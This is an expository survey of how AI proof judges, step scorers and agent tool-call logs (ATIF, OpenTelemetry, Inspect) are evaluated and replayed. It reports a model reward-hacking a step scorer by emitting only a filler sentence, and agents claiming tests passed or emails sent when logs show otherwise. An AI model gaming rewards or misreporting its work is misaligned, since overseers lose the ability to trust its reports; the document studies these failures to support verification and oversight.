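A general model has to reject bad proofs without rejecting good ones. Kong and colleagues tested this on 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted fewer of the valid proofs (78.9%) but rejected more of the invalid ones (73.3%). It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. For example, it objected to conventional omissions and harmless choices of notation.

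Kong and colleagues also compared each model's reasons with the experts' notes. When they counted only rejections with suitable reasons, GPT-5.5's figure fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. This means it based some of its correct verdicts on objections the experts did not share.

Newer general models have since come out, but the same trade-off applies to any judge. One remedy is to run a judge several times and accept a proof only if every run accepts it. Kong and colleagues used eight runs of a model they had trained on expert annotations, and it scored 82.1 on 94 held-out proofs, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Most of the improvement came from training, and the repeated runs raised the score from 79.1 to 82.1.

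Human experts also disagree about marks. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* planted errors in solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and had two experts mark 48 of the resulting solutions out of 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their marks still agreed more closely with each other than any of the 20 models' marks did with theirs.

### When a score becomes a training reward

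Developers also use step scorers to train other models, rewarding traces that score well. This is a much harder test of a scorer than a benchmark is, because the model being trained can learn whatever raises the score. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from a high-school competition, with the score as the only reward.

With one scorer from the company Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never went above about 4%. To find out what had improved, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The model had averaged 0.246 before training, so by this measure 43% of the gain came from wording.

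The other scorer, from Alibaba's Qwen team, gave a perfect reward within the first 100 rounds of training, while accuracy fell to zero. The model being trained had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward was the score of the worst step, and a checker that looks only for errors finds none in this sentence, even though it does nothing to solve the problem.

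The trained model was small and could solve almost none of the problems before training, so there was little good reasoning to reinforce. The experiment therefore shows only that these two scorers can be exploited. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with a check of the final answer, which would have given the empty sentence no credit.

### Theoria's record of changes

A score such as 0.8 also does not show which premise or inference is doubtful. Theoria, an open-source system (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026), still uses language models as judges but asks them narrower questions. One model, the solver, answers a problem in prose. Another, the formalizer, rewrites the answer as a sequence of states. Each state is a list of claims in ordinary language. The first entry is the answer, which is "ANSWER = ?" in the initial state.

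A step leads from one state to the next and has one of three kinds of justification:

- **Citation** refers to a theorem, definition or law. The result must exist, and its conditions must hold in the current state.
- **Computation** covers arithmetic, algebra and other operations with a definite result.
- **Problem-given** brings in a fact that the problem states directly. Anything that merely follows from the problem needs a citation or a computation.

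The central rule is that the justification must account for every change between the two states, so a step can fail even if everything in the new state is true. Saldivar and Slivinski write the rule as Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L(eᵢ), in slightly simplified notation. Δ is the set of changes from one state to the next, and L is the set of changes that the evidence eᵢ permits, given the earlier state and the problem. Any premise the evidence needs must already be in the earlier state.

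Theoria uses a different judge for each kind of justification, and another to compare the initial state with the problem. A filter can overrule a judge, but only when all of the judge's objections are trivial. The filter is meant to prevent the kind of strictness that Kong and colleagues found in GPT-5.5. The system can also settle an objection by adding a standard published convention as an explicit assumption. Otherwise, the models try to repair the trace a limited number of times, and Theoria either certifies the answer or declines to give one.

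### A hidden premise

Suppose a problem asks for every real number x with x² = 3x, and the solver writes "divide both sides by x, so x = 3". The formalizer could turn this into:

```
State 0     ANSWER = ?
            x² = 3x

Step 1      computation: divide both sides by x

State 1     ANSWER = ?
            x = 3
```

The solver has missed the solution x = 0. Dividing by x is allowed only if x is not zero, and nothing in State 0 rules out x = 0. The judge sees one change, from x² = 3x to x = 3, and has to decide whether dividing by x justifies it. It does not, so the judge should reject the step.

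The formalizer might try to fix this by adding "x ≠ 0" to the state. That change would also need a justification, and none exists, since the problem doesn't state that x ≠ 0 and no computation produces it. A sound trace would rewrite the equation as x(x − 3) = 0 and cite the rule that a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. The new state would contain "x = 0 or x = 3".

Saldivar and Slivinski generalize this into a proposition. If the record of changes is complete, a hidden premise either appears as a claim without a justification or is missing from a state that needs it. A correct judge rejects the step in both cases.

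However, an unjustified "x ≠ 0" is easier to spot than a missing one. The unjustified condition is written on the page, but a judge can notice a missing one only by knowing that division requires it, just as in prose. The format shows the judge where to look but doesn't supply that knowledge. The proposition also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, and such a judge would have found the gap in the prose version too. Experiments are needed to find out whether the format helps judges who do make mistakes.

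### Unexposed errors and overlooked errors

To describe what the format can improve, Saldivar and Slivinski divide missed errors into two groups. An exposure failure occurs when nothing in the trace would let even a correct judge see the error. A judge failure occurs when the error is visible but the judge overlooks it. The overall miss rate is:

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(overlooked, if exposed)

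If a format leaves 10% of errors unexposed and the judge misses a tenth of the rest, 19% of errors go undetected. A better judge can reduce only the 9% that the first judge missed, and exposing the other 10% would require a different format.

Saldivar and Slivinski predict that their format will help with hidden premises, which must appear as changes, and with fabricated citations, which a judge receives separately and can look up. They expect little or no benefit for arithmetic errors, which are just as visible in prose, or for real theorems used where their conditions do not hold, because the judge needs the same mathematical knowledge in either format.

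### The test with planted errors

To test these predictions, they used a model to generate 95 proofs in 15 fields, from algebra to economics, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5, with web search, judged every proof in two ways. In one, it checked each step in Theoria's format, which shows the states before and after the step. In the other, it read the whole proof and gave a single verdict.

| Planted error | Caught step by step (Theoria) | Caught by whole-answer judge |
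|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| All | 90 of 95 (94.7%) | 79 of 95 (83.2%) |

Theoria caught 12 errors that the whole-answer judge missed, while the judge caught one that Theoria missed. Such a lopsided split would rarely happen by chance. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0017, which matches a one-sided test; the two-sided value is 0.0034. Hidden premises account for nine of the net 11 extra catches, as predicted. The advantage on fabricated citations is only two proofs, which is too few to confirm anything.

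Several explanations are possible. One is that a stricter judge catches more errors simply by rejecting more proofs. The test included 15 proofs with no planted error, but the paper doesn't report how many of them each method rejected. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic, which is some evidence against this explanation, but both were near the maximum score there. In a smaller test with 24 handmade faulty proofs and 6 sound ones, Theoria caught all 24 faulty proofs and the whole-answer judge caught 22. Neither rejected a sound proof in its final verdict.

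Besides recording changes, Theoria's version split the proof into steps, used specialized judges and made many calls to the model, while the other method made one. Splitting alone may help. Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5 located first errors better when it had to give a verdict on every step (75.7) than when asked only for the first error (69.7). Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 52.5 to 62.8, although some weaker models got worse. Measuring what the states add would require comparing Theoria with a judge that reads ordinary prose one step at a time.

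### The test on expert problems

Theoria's advantage disappeared when Saldivar and Slivinski tested it on real answers. They used 185 problems from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts in many fields. The solver answered 155 correctly (83.8%). Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key.

For comparison, two models read each answer as a whole and gave it a confidence score, and the researchers kept the 105 answers each model scored highest. Of these, 97 were correct for Claude Opus and 98 for a GPT-5.5 system. The differences between methods are far too small to show that any of them, including Theoria, is more precise.

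Fixing the number of certified answers at 105 is artificial, so the researchers also let Claude Opus decide when to abstain. It certified 148 answers, of which 134 were correct (90.5%, compared with Theoria's 91.4%). Theoria certified fewer wrong answers, 9 compared with 14, but mainly because it certified fewer answers overall. Of the 80 answers Theoria declined to certify, 58 were correct.

Saldivar and Slivinski also report a precision of 100% under "favorable" grading, which gives credit when a certified answer is defensible but differs from the answer key. Language models decided which answers were defensible, and a later panel of four models agreed with the key in one of the nine disputed cases. The whole-answer judges' scores do not include this credit, so the 100% cannot be compared with them.

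### How both results can hold

The planted-error test measures how often a judge notices a known fault, and the researchers chose the mix of faults, a third of which were hidden premises. Without those, Theoria's lead shrinks to 61 of 63 compared with 59 of 63. Nobody has classified the solver's 30 real mistakes by type. If most were misreadings or gaps in knowledge, the format would probably not help much.

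The second test also scores only final answers, and a proof with a hidden premise can still reach the right answer. If a problem had asked for the positive solution of x² = 3x, a trace that divided by x without saying why this is allowed would still get the correct answer, 3. A strict judge would be right to reject this trace, but doing so would not raise precision. Precision on answers is therefore a poor measure of how well a system finds faulty steps.

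A whole-answer judge can also use clues that have little to do with the argument, such as how easy the question looks. Theoria has to decline an answer if the formalizer can't express the reasoning in its format, even if the answer is right. On 65 graduate-level science questions, it certified 34 answers, 33 of them correct, and declined 26 other correct answers. In organic chemistry, it certified only 7 of 22.

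The methods tend to make different mistakes. Theoria and Claude Opus shared two of the 14 errors that at least one of them made, and Theoria and the GPT-5.5 system shared four of 11. These counts come from a flawed list, which has eight errors for Theoria instead of nine and omits three of the nine disputed cases. Saldivar and Slivinski also write that no two methods failed on the same problem, but their table has two problems that all three got wrong. The four-model panel could not settle either one, so errors in the answer key may be partly responsible.

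Low overlap makes the methods more useful together. Theoria and Claude Opus agreed in certifying 77 answers, of which 74 (96.1%) were correct. But precision usually rises when a system certifies fewer answers, and Claude Opus might have done as well on its own 77 most confident choices. A majority vote of the three methods is a fairer comparison because it certified more answers than the GPT-5.5 system alone. It certified 109, of which 102 were correct. This is a small gain of four correct answers over the GPT-5.5 system, with the same number of errors (seven).

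### Errors that leave no visible change

Theoria's guarantee holds only if the states record everything that changes in the argument, and a language model writes those states. The judge, not a program, compares the states to find what changed, which is harder if the formalizer rewords the whole list of claims when only one has changed. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest naming each addition, deletion and substitution explicitly, and sending computations to algebra software or a solver, which would make at least those steps mechanical.

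Even a perfect comparison of states would miss some errors. Suppose the problem is to count the ways to choose at most two of five books, but the initial state has "at least two". Every later step can be correct, and the answer will still be 26 instead of 16. The judge of the initial state might catch this, but if it misreads the problem in the same way, nothing later in the trace will reveal the error.

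A word can also change its meaning between steps. One step might compute the average salary at a company as the mean, and a later step might state that half the staff earn at least the average, which is true of the median. The claim about the average does not change from one state to the next, so a judge has no difference to question. Saldivar and Slivinski state as a proposition that if an error changes no state and every justification passes, no judge who sees only the trace can detect it.

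None of the five kinds of planted error was a misreading of the problem, so the 94.7% doesn't measure how often Theoria would catch one. Such mistakes may be common in hard problems. Kong and colleagues classified 94 failed proofs by GPT-5.5, and the largest group was the 41 that were based on a misinterpretation of the problem or had the wrong goal.

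## What tool-call logs record

The model writes every line of a written argument, including the states that Theoria's judges compare. An agent's trajectory also contains text from outside the model, such as the results the agent reads after it searches the web, runs code or edits files. A checker can compare the model's claims with those results if the log keeps them and links each one to the request that produced it.

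### From request to result

A model uses tools through a surrounding program, which sends it the user's question and a list of tools with each tool's name, purpose and parameters. To use one, the model writes a request that names the tool and supplies the arguments. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then either answers or makes another request.

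OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a set of shared formats for monitoring software, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model requests `get_weather` with the location "Paris", the tool returns "rainy, 57°F", and the model turns this into a sentence. The request and the result have the same identifier (ID).

The ID matters mainly when the model makes several calls at once. Suppose the user asks about the weather in Paris and London, and the model requests both together. Both requests name the same function, and the London result may arrive first. If the log held only "rainy, 57°F" and "sunny, 64°F" in order of arrival, a reader could match each result to the wrong city. If one request failed without a result, the reader couldn't tell which city the remaining result described. The reader can avoid both problems by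 matching the ID on each result to the ID on its request.

The ID in a tool call has to match the ID in its result exactly. In OpenTelemetry's example, the ID in the result starts with a stray space, so a strict comparison would fail.

### A share price in ATIF

Harbor is a framework for testing agents in isolated containers, made by the team behind the benchmark Terminal-Bench. Its Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) stores an agent's run as JSON, a common text format for structured data. Harbor can produce ATIF files for many agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. Developers use the files for debugging and for training models. Other organizations have also adopted the format. Transluce, for example, provides a converter that imports ATIF files into its analysis tool, Docent.

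Harbor's documentation gives an example with three steps. The user asks for the price of Alphabet shares, the agent looks it up, and the agent reports $185.35. The middle step looks like this, with the text and the call ID shortened:

```
{
  "step_id": 2,
  "source": "agent",
  "message": "I will search for the price.",
  "reasoning_content": "This needs a current price, so I will call a tool.",
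  "tool_calls": [{
    "tool_call_id": "call_A",
    "function_name": "financial_search",
    "arguments": {"metric": "price", "ticker": "GOOGL"}
  }],
  "observation": {"results": [{
    "source_call_id": "call_A",
    "content": "GOOGL is trading at $185.35"
  }]},
  "metrics": {"prompt_tokens": 520, "completion_tokens": 80}
}
```

The `step_id` gives the step's position, and `source` is `user`, `agent` or `system`. The `message` field holds the visible text, and the optional `reasoning_content` field holds any reasoning text that the agent's software makes available.

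Both `tool_calls` and the results under `observation` are lists, so one step can hold several requests and their results. Each result's `source_call_id` identifies the request that produced it. The `metrics` include counts of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In the full example, they also include the number of prompt tokens that came from a cache (200 of 520) and the cost of the step ($0.00045).

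At the top of the file, `schema_version` gives the version of ATIF, and `agent` gives the agent's name and version and, optionally, the model. An optional summary at the end totals the metrics, here 1,120 prompt tokens, 124 completion tokens and a cost of $0.00078.

The Go programming language project (2026) has its own code for handling ATIF, in which a comment defines a step as a system prompt, a user message or a complete agent turn. A checker would often need a smaller unit, because one turn may contain five tool calls that each need a verdict.

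### What the validator checks

Harbor supplies a validator that tests whether a file follows the format. PyPI's *atif*, an independent library, enforces much the same rules:

- Required fields are present, and all fields have the right type.
- Step numbers start at 1 and have no gaps.
- Timestamps follow the standard ISO 8601 format.
- Fields meant for agents appear only on agent steps.
- A result that cites a tool call cites one that exists.
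- Embedded subagent trajectories have unique IDs.
- Each piece of content is either text or a media file of the stated type.

The validator reports all errors at once. In one of Harbor's examples, it finds that the first step is numbered 0 and that the agent has no name.

These rules cover only the form of the file. If someone changed the price in the tool result to $158.35, the file would still pass, even though the agent's answer of $185.35 would no longer match. The rule about IDs prevents a result from citing a nonexistent request, but it doesn't require every request to have a result. NVIDIA's *nat.atif*, a reference for the company's version of the format, lists the ID on a result as optional.

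In a sample log in the Go project's repository, the agent's commands are in a block of text inside a message, and the terminal output has no call ID. Harbor's own agent, Terminus-2, has a setting that saves the model's raw responses this way, which is useful for training. But a checker that looked for requests under `tool_calls` would find none.

### From version 1.0 to 1.8

Harbor's documentation lists nine versions of ATIF:

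| Version | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | First specification |
| 1.1 | `extra`, a free-form field for the whole file |
| 1.2 | Results on system steps |
| 1.3 | Numerical IDs of the tokens the model wrote |
| 1.4 | Numerical IDs of the tokens in the prompt |
| 1.5 | Tool definitions |
| 1.6 | Images |
| 1.7 | Subagent trajectories in the same file; `extra` on tool calls and results |
| 1.8 (current) | Audio |

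Several of the additions serve training, but the biggest change for a checker came in version 1.7. An agent can hand part of its task to a subagent, which produces a separate trajectory. In version 1.6, the main log referred to that trajectory by a session ID, which is ambiguous if two subagents in one run share an ID. NVIDIA explains that from version 1.7, the reference must contain either the unique ID of a trajectory embedded in the same file or the path to another file. A reference with only a session ID no longer passes validation.

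An embedded trajectory has the same structure as the main one, so it can contain subagents too. A program can then follow a delegated task down to the individual tool calls without searching for other files.

Terminus-2 uses subagents to shorten its history. By default, it does this when the model's context, the text it can take in at once, has room for fewer than 8,000 more tokens. One subagent summarizes the history, a second reads only the summary and asks about anything missing, and a third answers from the full history. The main agent then continues from the summary, the questions and the answers.

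The main file normally shows all the main agent's steps as one continuous sequence, and Harbor cautions that readers can't recover the true conversation from it. A checker might assume that at step 40 the model could still read an exact tool result from step 5, when it had only a summary. Terminus-2 can avoid this problem by starting a new file after each summary.

Software doesn't always keep up with new versions of a format. NVIDIA's reference has no type for audio and accepts only files labelled 1.0 to 1.7, so it would reject a file labelled 1.8 even if it contained only text.

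### OpenTelemetry's timed records

OpenTelemetry's conventions serve engineers who run software and want to know what was slow, what failed and what it cost. The basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named attributes. A span can have a parent, so the spans from one request form a tree. With invented times, the share-price example could look like this:

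```
invoke_agent my-agent                 10:30:00.0 to 10:30:05.0
    chat model-x                      10:30:00.1 to 10:30:02.0   520 tokens in, 80 out
    execute_tool financial_search     10:30:02.0 to 10:30:04.1
    chat model-x                      10:30:04.2 to 10:30:05.0   600 tokens in, 44 out
```

The tree shows that the search took 2.1 seconds of a five-second run. ATIF has an optional timestamp for each step but no standard field for how long a tool took. The top span follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which also covers the agent's name and version and the conversation ID.

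By default, the `execute_tool` span records little about the call. In the April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's conventions, the only required attributes are the operation's name and, if the tool failed, an error type. The tool's name and the call ID are "recommended". The arguments and the result are "opt-in", so the software leaves them out unless someone turns them on. A log that follows the conventions could therefore show that `financial_search` ran for 2.1 seconds without showing the ticker or the price.

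OpenTelemetry also leaves out the system instructions and the messages to and from the model by default, because they often contain private information and take up a lot of space. Developers can instead record them on the spans, or store them elsewhere and record a reference. The conventions don't yet define a common format for such a reference, so a checker would need to know how each developer wrote it.

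A log may be incomplete even with message content turned on, because the software may offer ways to filter or shorten messages. It may also run a developer's own code, which can change messages before they are logged. This is useful for removing personal data, but a checker could then be reading something different from what the model read.

OpenTelemetry has an advantage over ATIF when the content is complete. The record of each model call can include the whole chat history the model received, in order, so a checker can see whether an early tool result was still in it. The conventions also recommend recording settings such as the temperature, which controls randomness, and the token limit. ATIF has no standard fields for these two settings, and Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to report such conditions.

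### Conventions that are still changing

Greptime (2026) describes how the conventions changed with each release. Version 1.37 reorganized the chat history because a separate event for every message had made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.38 added an event for evaluations. Version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens and required the tool's name in the title of an `execute_tool` span.

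Such changes can break a checker. For instance, version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the new name misses older logs. It can also miss new logs, because OpenTelemetry advises software built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep its old output by default until a user chooses the new one.

OpenTelemetry has moved its generative AI conventions from its main set to a separate repository, according to *Moved*, the notice that replaced the old page. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI models, reports that the move came with version 1.42.0 of the main set in June 2026. The new repository had no official release by August 21, 2026, so version 1.41 of the main set was the last numbered release to contain the conventions as current definitions. Their status is still "Development", so the fields a checker relies on are likely to change.

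TrueFoundry distinguishes moving data from agreeing on its meaning. Two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data that any compatible system can receive, yet describe the same model call differently.

### Inspect's evaluation logs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, develops Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models. Inspect writes one log for each task in an evaluation. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes the contents, which include:

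- `version`, the version of the file format, currently 2
- `status`, which is "success" only if the run finished properly
- `eval`, with the task, the model and the time
- `plan`, with the methods and model settings used
- `results` and `stats`, with overall scores and token counts
- `samples`, with every attempt at every problem

A sample records one attempt at one problem, including the input, the target answer, the model's output and the score. UK AISI's programming reference, *inspect_ai.log*, also describes several larger parts. The `messages` hold the conversation, including tool calls and results. The `events` record what happened in more detail, and the `store` holds values that the evaluation code has saved. Long texts and images that appear in several places go into `attachments`, so a program that reads the events usually has to look up the full content there.

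Logging the full input of every model call takes a lot of space. In a 100-message conversation where each call repeats all the earlier messages, the log contains 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 copies of messages. Newer versions of Inspect store each repeated message once. On typical agent benchmarks, this and better compression shrink the logs to about a tenth of their former size. A single command converts an old log to the new layout.

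Inspect also saves some of the raw data it exchanges with the model's provider. By default, it keeps the full request and response for the first few calls to each model and for every failed call, but an evaluator can choose to keep them for every call. For most major providers, it also records the provider's request IDs, so an evaluator can ask the provider about a particular call.

An evaluator who finds a scoring error can correct the log with a function that keeps the old score and records who changed it, when and, optionally, why. Evaluators can also mark a sample as invalid. The log can also record changes to settings during a run and who made them. But the documentation shows how to load a log, edit it directly and save it again, so the score history covers only changes made with the correction function.

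Some operations on an Inspect log run code. For example, retrying a failed evaluation runs the task file, scorers and other code named in the log, and UK AISI warns users to retry only logs they trust. An LRAT checker, by contrast, only reads a list of clauses and hints.

### The three formats compared

| | ATIF | OpenTelemetry | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Sharing agent runs for debugging and training | Monitoring software in use | Recording evaluations |
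| Main unit | Message or agent turn | Timed operation (span) | One attempt at one problem (sample) |
| Nesting | Subagent trajectories inside a trajectory | Spans inside spans | Messages and events inside samples |
| Tool results | Optional field, linked to the request by call ID | Opt-in | In messages and events |
| Reasoning text | Optional field | At most in opt-in messages | In messages, if the provider returns it |
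| Environment state | No field | No field | Only values saved by the evaluation code |
| Dependencies | Result to request | Span to parent span; call ID recommended | Result to request |
| Verdicts | None | Optional evaluation event | Score for each sample |

For the share-price question, a checker can use an ATIF file or an Inspect log to see which tool the agent called, what it asked for and whether the answer repeats the price the tool returned. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the checker can see only that the search ran, how long it took and whether it failed. The Inspect log also includes a score showing whether the answer was graded correct. Harbor's tests write their result to a separate file, so an ATIF file alone doesn't show whether the agent succeeded.

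A log can also help a checker decide whether a request was properly formed, but only if it includes the tool's definition. OpenTelemetry's example is a weather tool that requires both a location and a unit of temperature. A program with that definition could reject a request that omitted the unit. ATIF has had an optional field for tool definitions since version 1.5, while OpenTelemetry advises against recording them by default because they can be large.

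### What a step-level checker would still need

Suppose the user had asked for the value of 40 Alphabet shares and the agent had answered "$7,414". The figure is correct (40 × $185.35), but it doesn't appear in any tool result, so a checker would have to guess that the agent multiplied the price by 40. If the agent had also looked up Alphabet's other class of shares, the checker would have to guess which price it used. The call IDs link each price to its request, but none of the three formats has a standard field that links a later statement to the results behind it. OpenTelemetry's tree records which operation contained another, but not which facts the model used.

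The formats also have no separate field for a claim. The agent's conclusion is part of a prose message, which a checker first has to split into claims, as with a chain of thought. In ATIF, the tool's result is also usually a sentence, so the checker has to extract the number from it. In OpenTelemetry, the result should be structured, with a high of 75 and a low of 60 in separate fields, for example, which makes it easier to compare with a claim.

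Changes to the environment are harder still to check. In another of Harbor's examples, an agent writes "Hello, world!" to a file and the tool returns "File created successfully". The log contains the request and the response but not the file. VAL can work out every state of a plan from its actions because the domain file defines what each action does, but no such definition exists for an arbitrary command on a computer. Harbor can load an ATIF trajectory so that another agent can continue the conversation, but this doesn't restore the files in the original agent's environment.

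Finally, a checker needs a place to record its verdict on each step. Inspect's standard score covers a whole sample, so an agent could make three bad tool calls, recover and still receive full marks. In ATIF, a developer could put verdicts in the `extra` fields, but other programs would have no standard way to find or interpret them. NVIDIA already uses these fields to record which function made each tool call and when it started and finished. Another company's checker can open the file but can use those details only if its developers have learned NVIDIA's conventions.

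## Testing a tool-call log against what happened

A log can follow its format perfectly and still give a false picture of a run. Four tests can expose this, and each depends less than the one before on what the agent wrote:

1. The log fits its schema.
2. The agent's claims match the results in the log.
3. Replaying the run gives the same outcome.
4. Independent records of the environment agree with the log.

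### A well-formed log with a false claim

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug and run the tests. In shortened form, the log could look like this:

```
step 1  user    "Fix the discount bug and run the tests."
step 2  agent   call_A   edit_file("cart.py", ...)
                result for call_A:   1 line changed
step 3  agent   call_B   run("grep -c 'def test_' test_cart.py")
                result for call_B:   14
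step 4  agent   "I fixed the discount bug. All 14 tests pass."
```

This log would pass Harbor's validator if it were written as an ATIF file, because its steps are numbered without gaps and each result cites a real call. But the command in step 3 only counts the lines that define tests. No call in the log ran those tests, so the claim in step 4 fails the second test. The log could still pass the other two, because running the command again would return 14 and a copy of the files would show the edit. A checker therefore can't skip the second test just because a log passes a stronger one.

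The example resembles a real session in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), where an agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching through test files.

The second test is easy when a tool returns an explicit failure. *HINTBench* (2026) describes an agent that tells the user it sent an email after the email tool returned an error. Often, though, the agent did take a real action but claimed more than that action supported. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent started a plugin with a stand-in for the real client and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

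The order of events can matter too. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, although the agent had never run the version it delivered. The record contradicted nine reports in the study, all of which claimed that the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

False or misleading reports are common in some settings. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

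An action's absence from the log is evidence against a claim only if the log is complete. If a subagent ran the tests and its trajectory is in another file, a checker that reads only the main file would wrongly reject the claim that the tests were run.

### Three kinds of replay

The simplest way to replay a log is to call each tool again with the recorded arguments and compare the results. This works well when nothing in the environment has changed. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) rebuilt the agents' input files and reran 11,007 simulator calls with the same program and database. It compared 5,009 of the new reports with the stored ones. Of these, 4,971 were identical, and the rest differed only in the order of their lines. Rerunning a call that issues a refund or deletes a file is riskier, so a checker should do it only in a sandbox.

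A second method runs the agent's program again but feeds it stored results. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) saves the input and output each time an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. A full replay takes every output from the record, so it makes no model calls and tests only the ordinary code between those steps. A developer can also run selected calls live with new code.

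In one of their incidents, a tool read a dollar amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, instead of about $1,000 worth. The replay sends the same faulty request to a repaired tool and checks that the tool refuses it. This worked for all six incidents in their benchmark, but they used simulated models and wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together.

Stored results can't show whether the original results were true. They also don't cover new calls, since a call the agent didn't make in the original run has no stored result. Chronicle stops with an error if a call happens more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect a change in the order of calls if the counts stay the same.

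The third method restores a saved copy of the environment and continues from there. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that this copy has to include both the file system and the memory of running programs. In a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found that leaving out even a small part can matter (*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*).

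They saved 24 states, restored each one five times and continued each copy with a fixed script in place of a model. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots didn't include the position of the random number generator, so all five copies restarted the random sequence from the same wrong place. Saving the position removed every difference.

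Comparing copies with each other would have missed this fault, as would comparing final grades, because the grades never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers who rely on replay to publish a replay certificate, which gives a measurement of how often restored runs agree with an unedited reference run.

### Why replays differ

Web pages change between the run and the replay. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) warns that the same search query can return different text, rankings and sources on different days, and recommends storing the raw responses. *EverydayBench* (2026) measured the effect on scores by judging the agents' same finished work against live pages at different times. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30 days.

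Tools that read the clock cause similar trouble. One that checks whether a discount has expired can return "no" on Monday and "yes" on Tuesday for the same arguments. Chawla and Koul point out that their records don't capture such hidden inputs.

Random choices inside the environment can also change the result. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They tried it with the declared settings and then with the random number generator reset before every step. The number of successful replays also depended on what had to match:

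| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most mismatches with the declared settings came from text about when a login token would expire, which varied with the random numbers. Ignoring this text makes sense when the code is fixed, but a live agent might react to it.

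Even the strictest comparison can miss a difference. Two reconstructions of one run matched on all three counts. When Liu and Lu asked each to send a password reset code, both printed the same response but stored different data, because their random number generators were at different positions.

The model also adds randomness. Even when developers set its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next token, its output can vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines a similar effect from reusing stored computation, which can occur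 even when the server handles one request at a time. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini, an older small model, gave different output about a quarter of the time at temperature zero.

Some replay tools make this limit explicit. *NovaFabric* (2026) doesn't guarantee exact replay of calls to remote models. Its "exact" mode only reports whether the record has a fixed environment and a random seed for every call; it doesn't run anything.

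### Repeat runs as a baseline

An agent can act differently each time it runs the same task, so a difference between a log and its replay is hard to interpret without knowing how much ordinary runs differ. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data problems. All three runs reached the same decision on 84% of the problems, but they used the same set of tools on 56% and called them in the same order on 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative price, but only the first called the tool that alerts a human.

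The number of repeats affects such figures. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that k runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ. That is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight, so a fair comparison of two systems requires running each the same number of times.

*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a study of biomedical agents, shows how a baseline can change a conclusion. The researchers studied graphics processors that sometimes produced wrong numbers without an error message. They saved the faulty values and the correct ones from the same point in a search tool's computation. The same agent then used each set on healthy hardware to find scientific papers, cite sentences and decide whether they supported a claim. The researchers also ran the correct version twice.

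With the faulty values, the agent read different documents in 3 of 382 comparisons, cited different sentences in 5 and reached a different verdict in 2. Repeating the correct run produced these differences in 4, 8 and 2 cases. Without the repeat, the researchers could have blamed the hardware for differences no larger than the agent's normal variation.

They did find real effects when they chose cases in which the faulty values had changed the search results. They ran 27 such cases on each of two small models. In three cases with one model and four with the other, the same change in citations appeared in all eight further rounds, while the two correct runs agreed with each other. The verdicts stayed the same. These seven results cover only two scientific claims. In one of them, both versions gave the correct verdict but cited different sentences, neither of which supported the claim.

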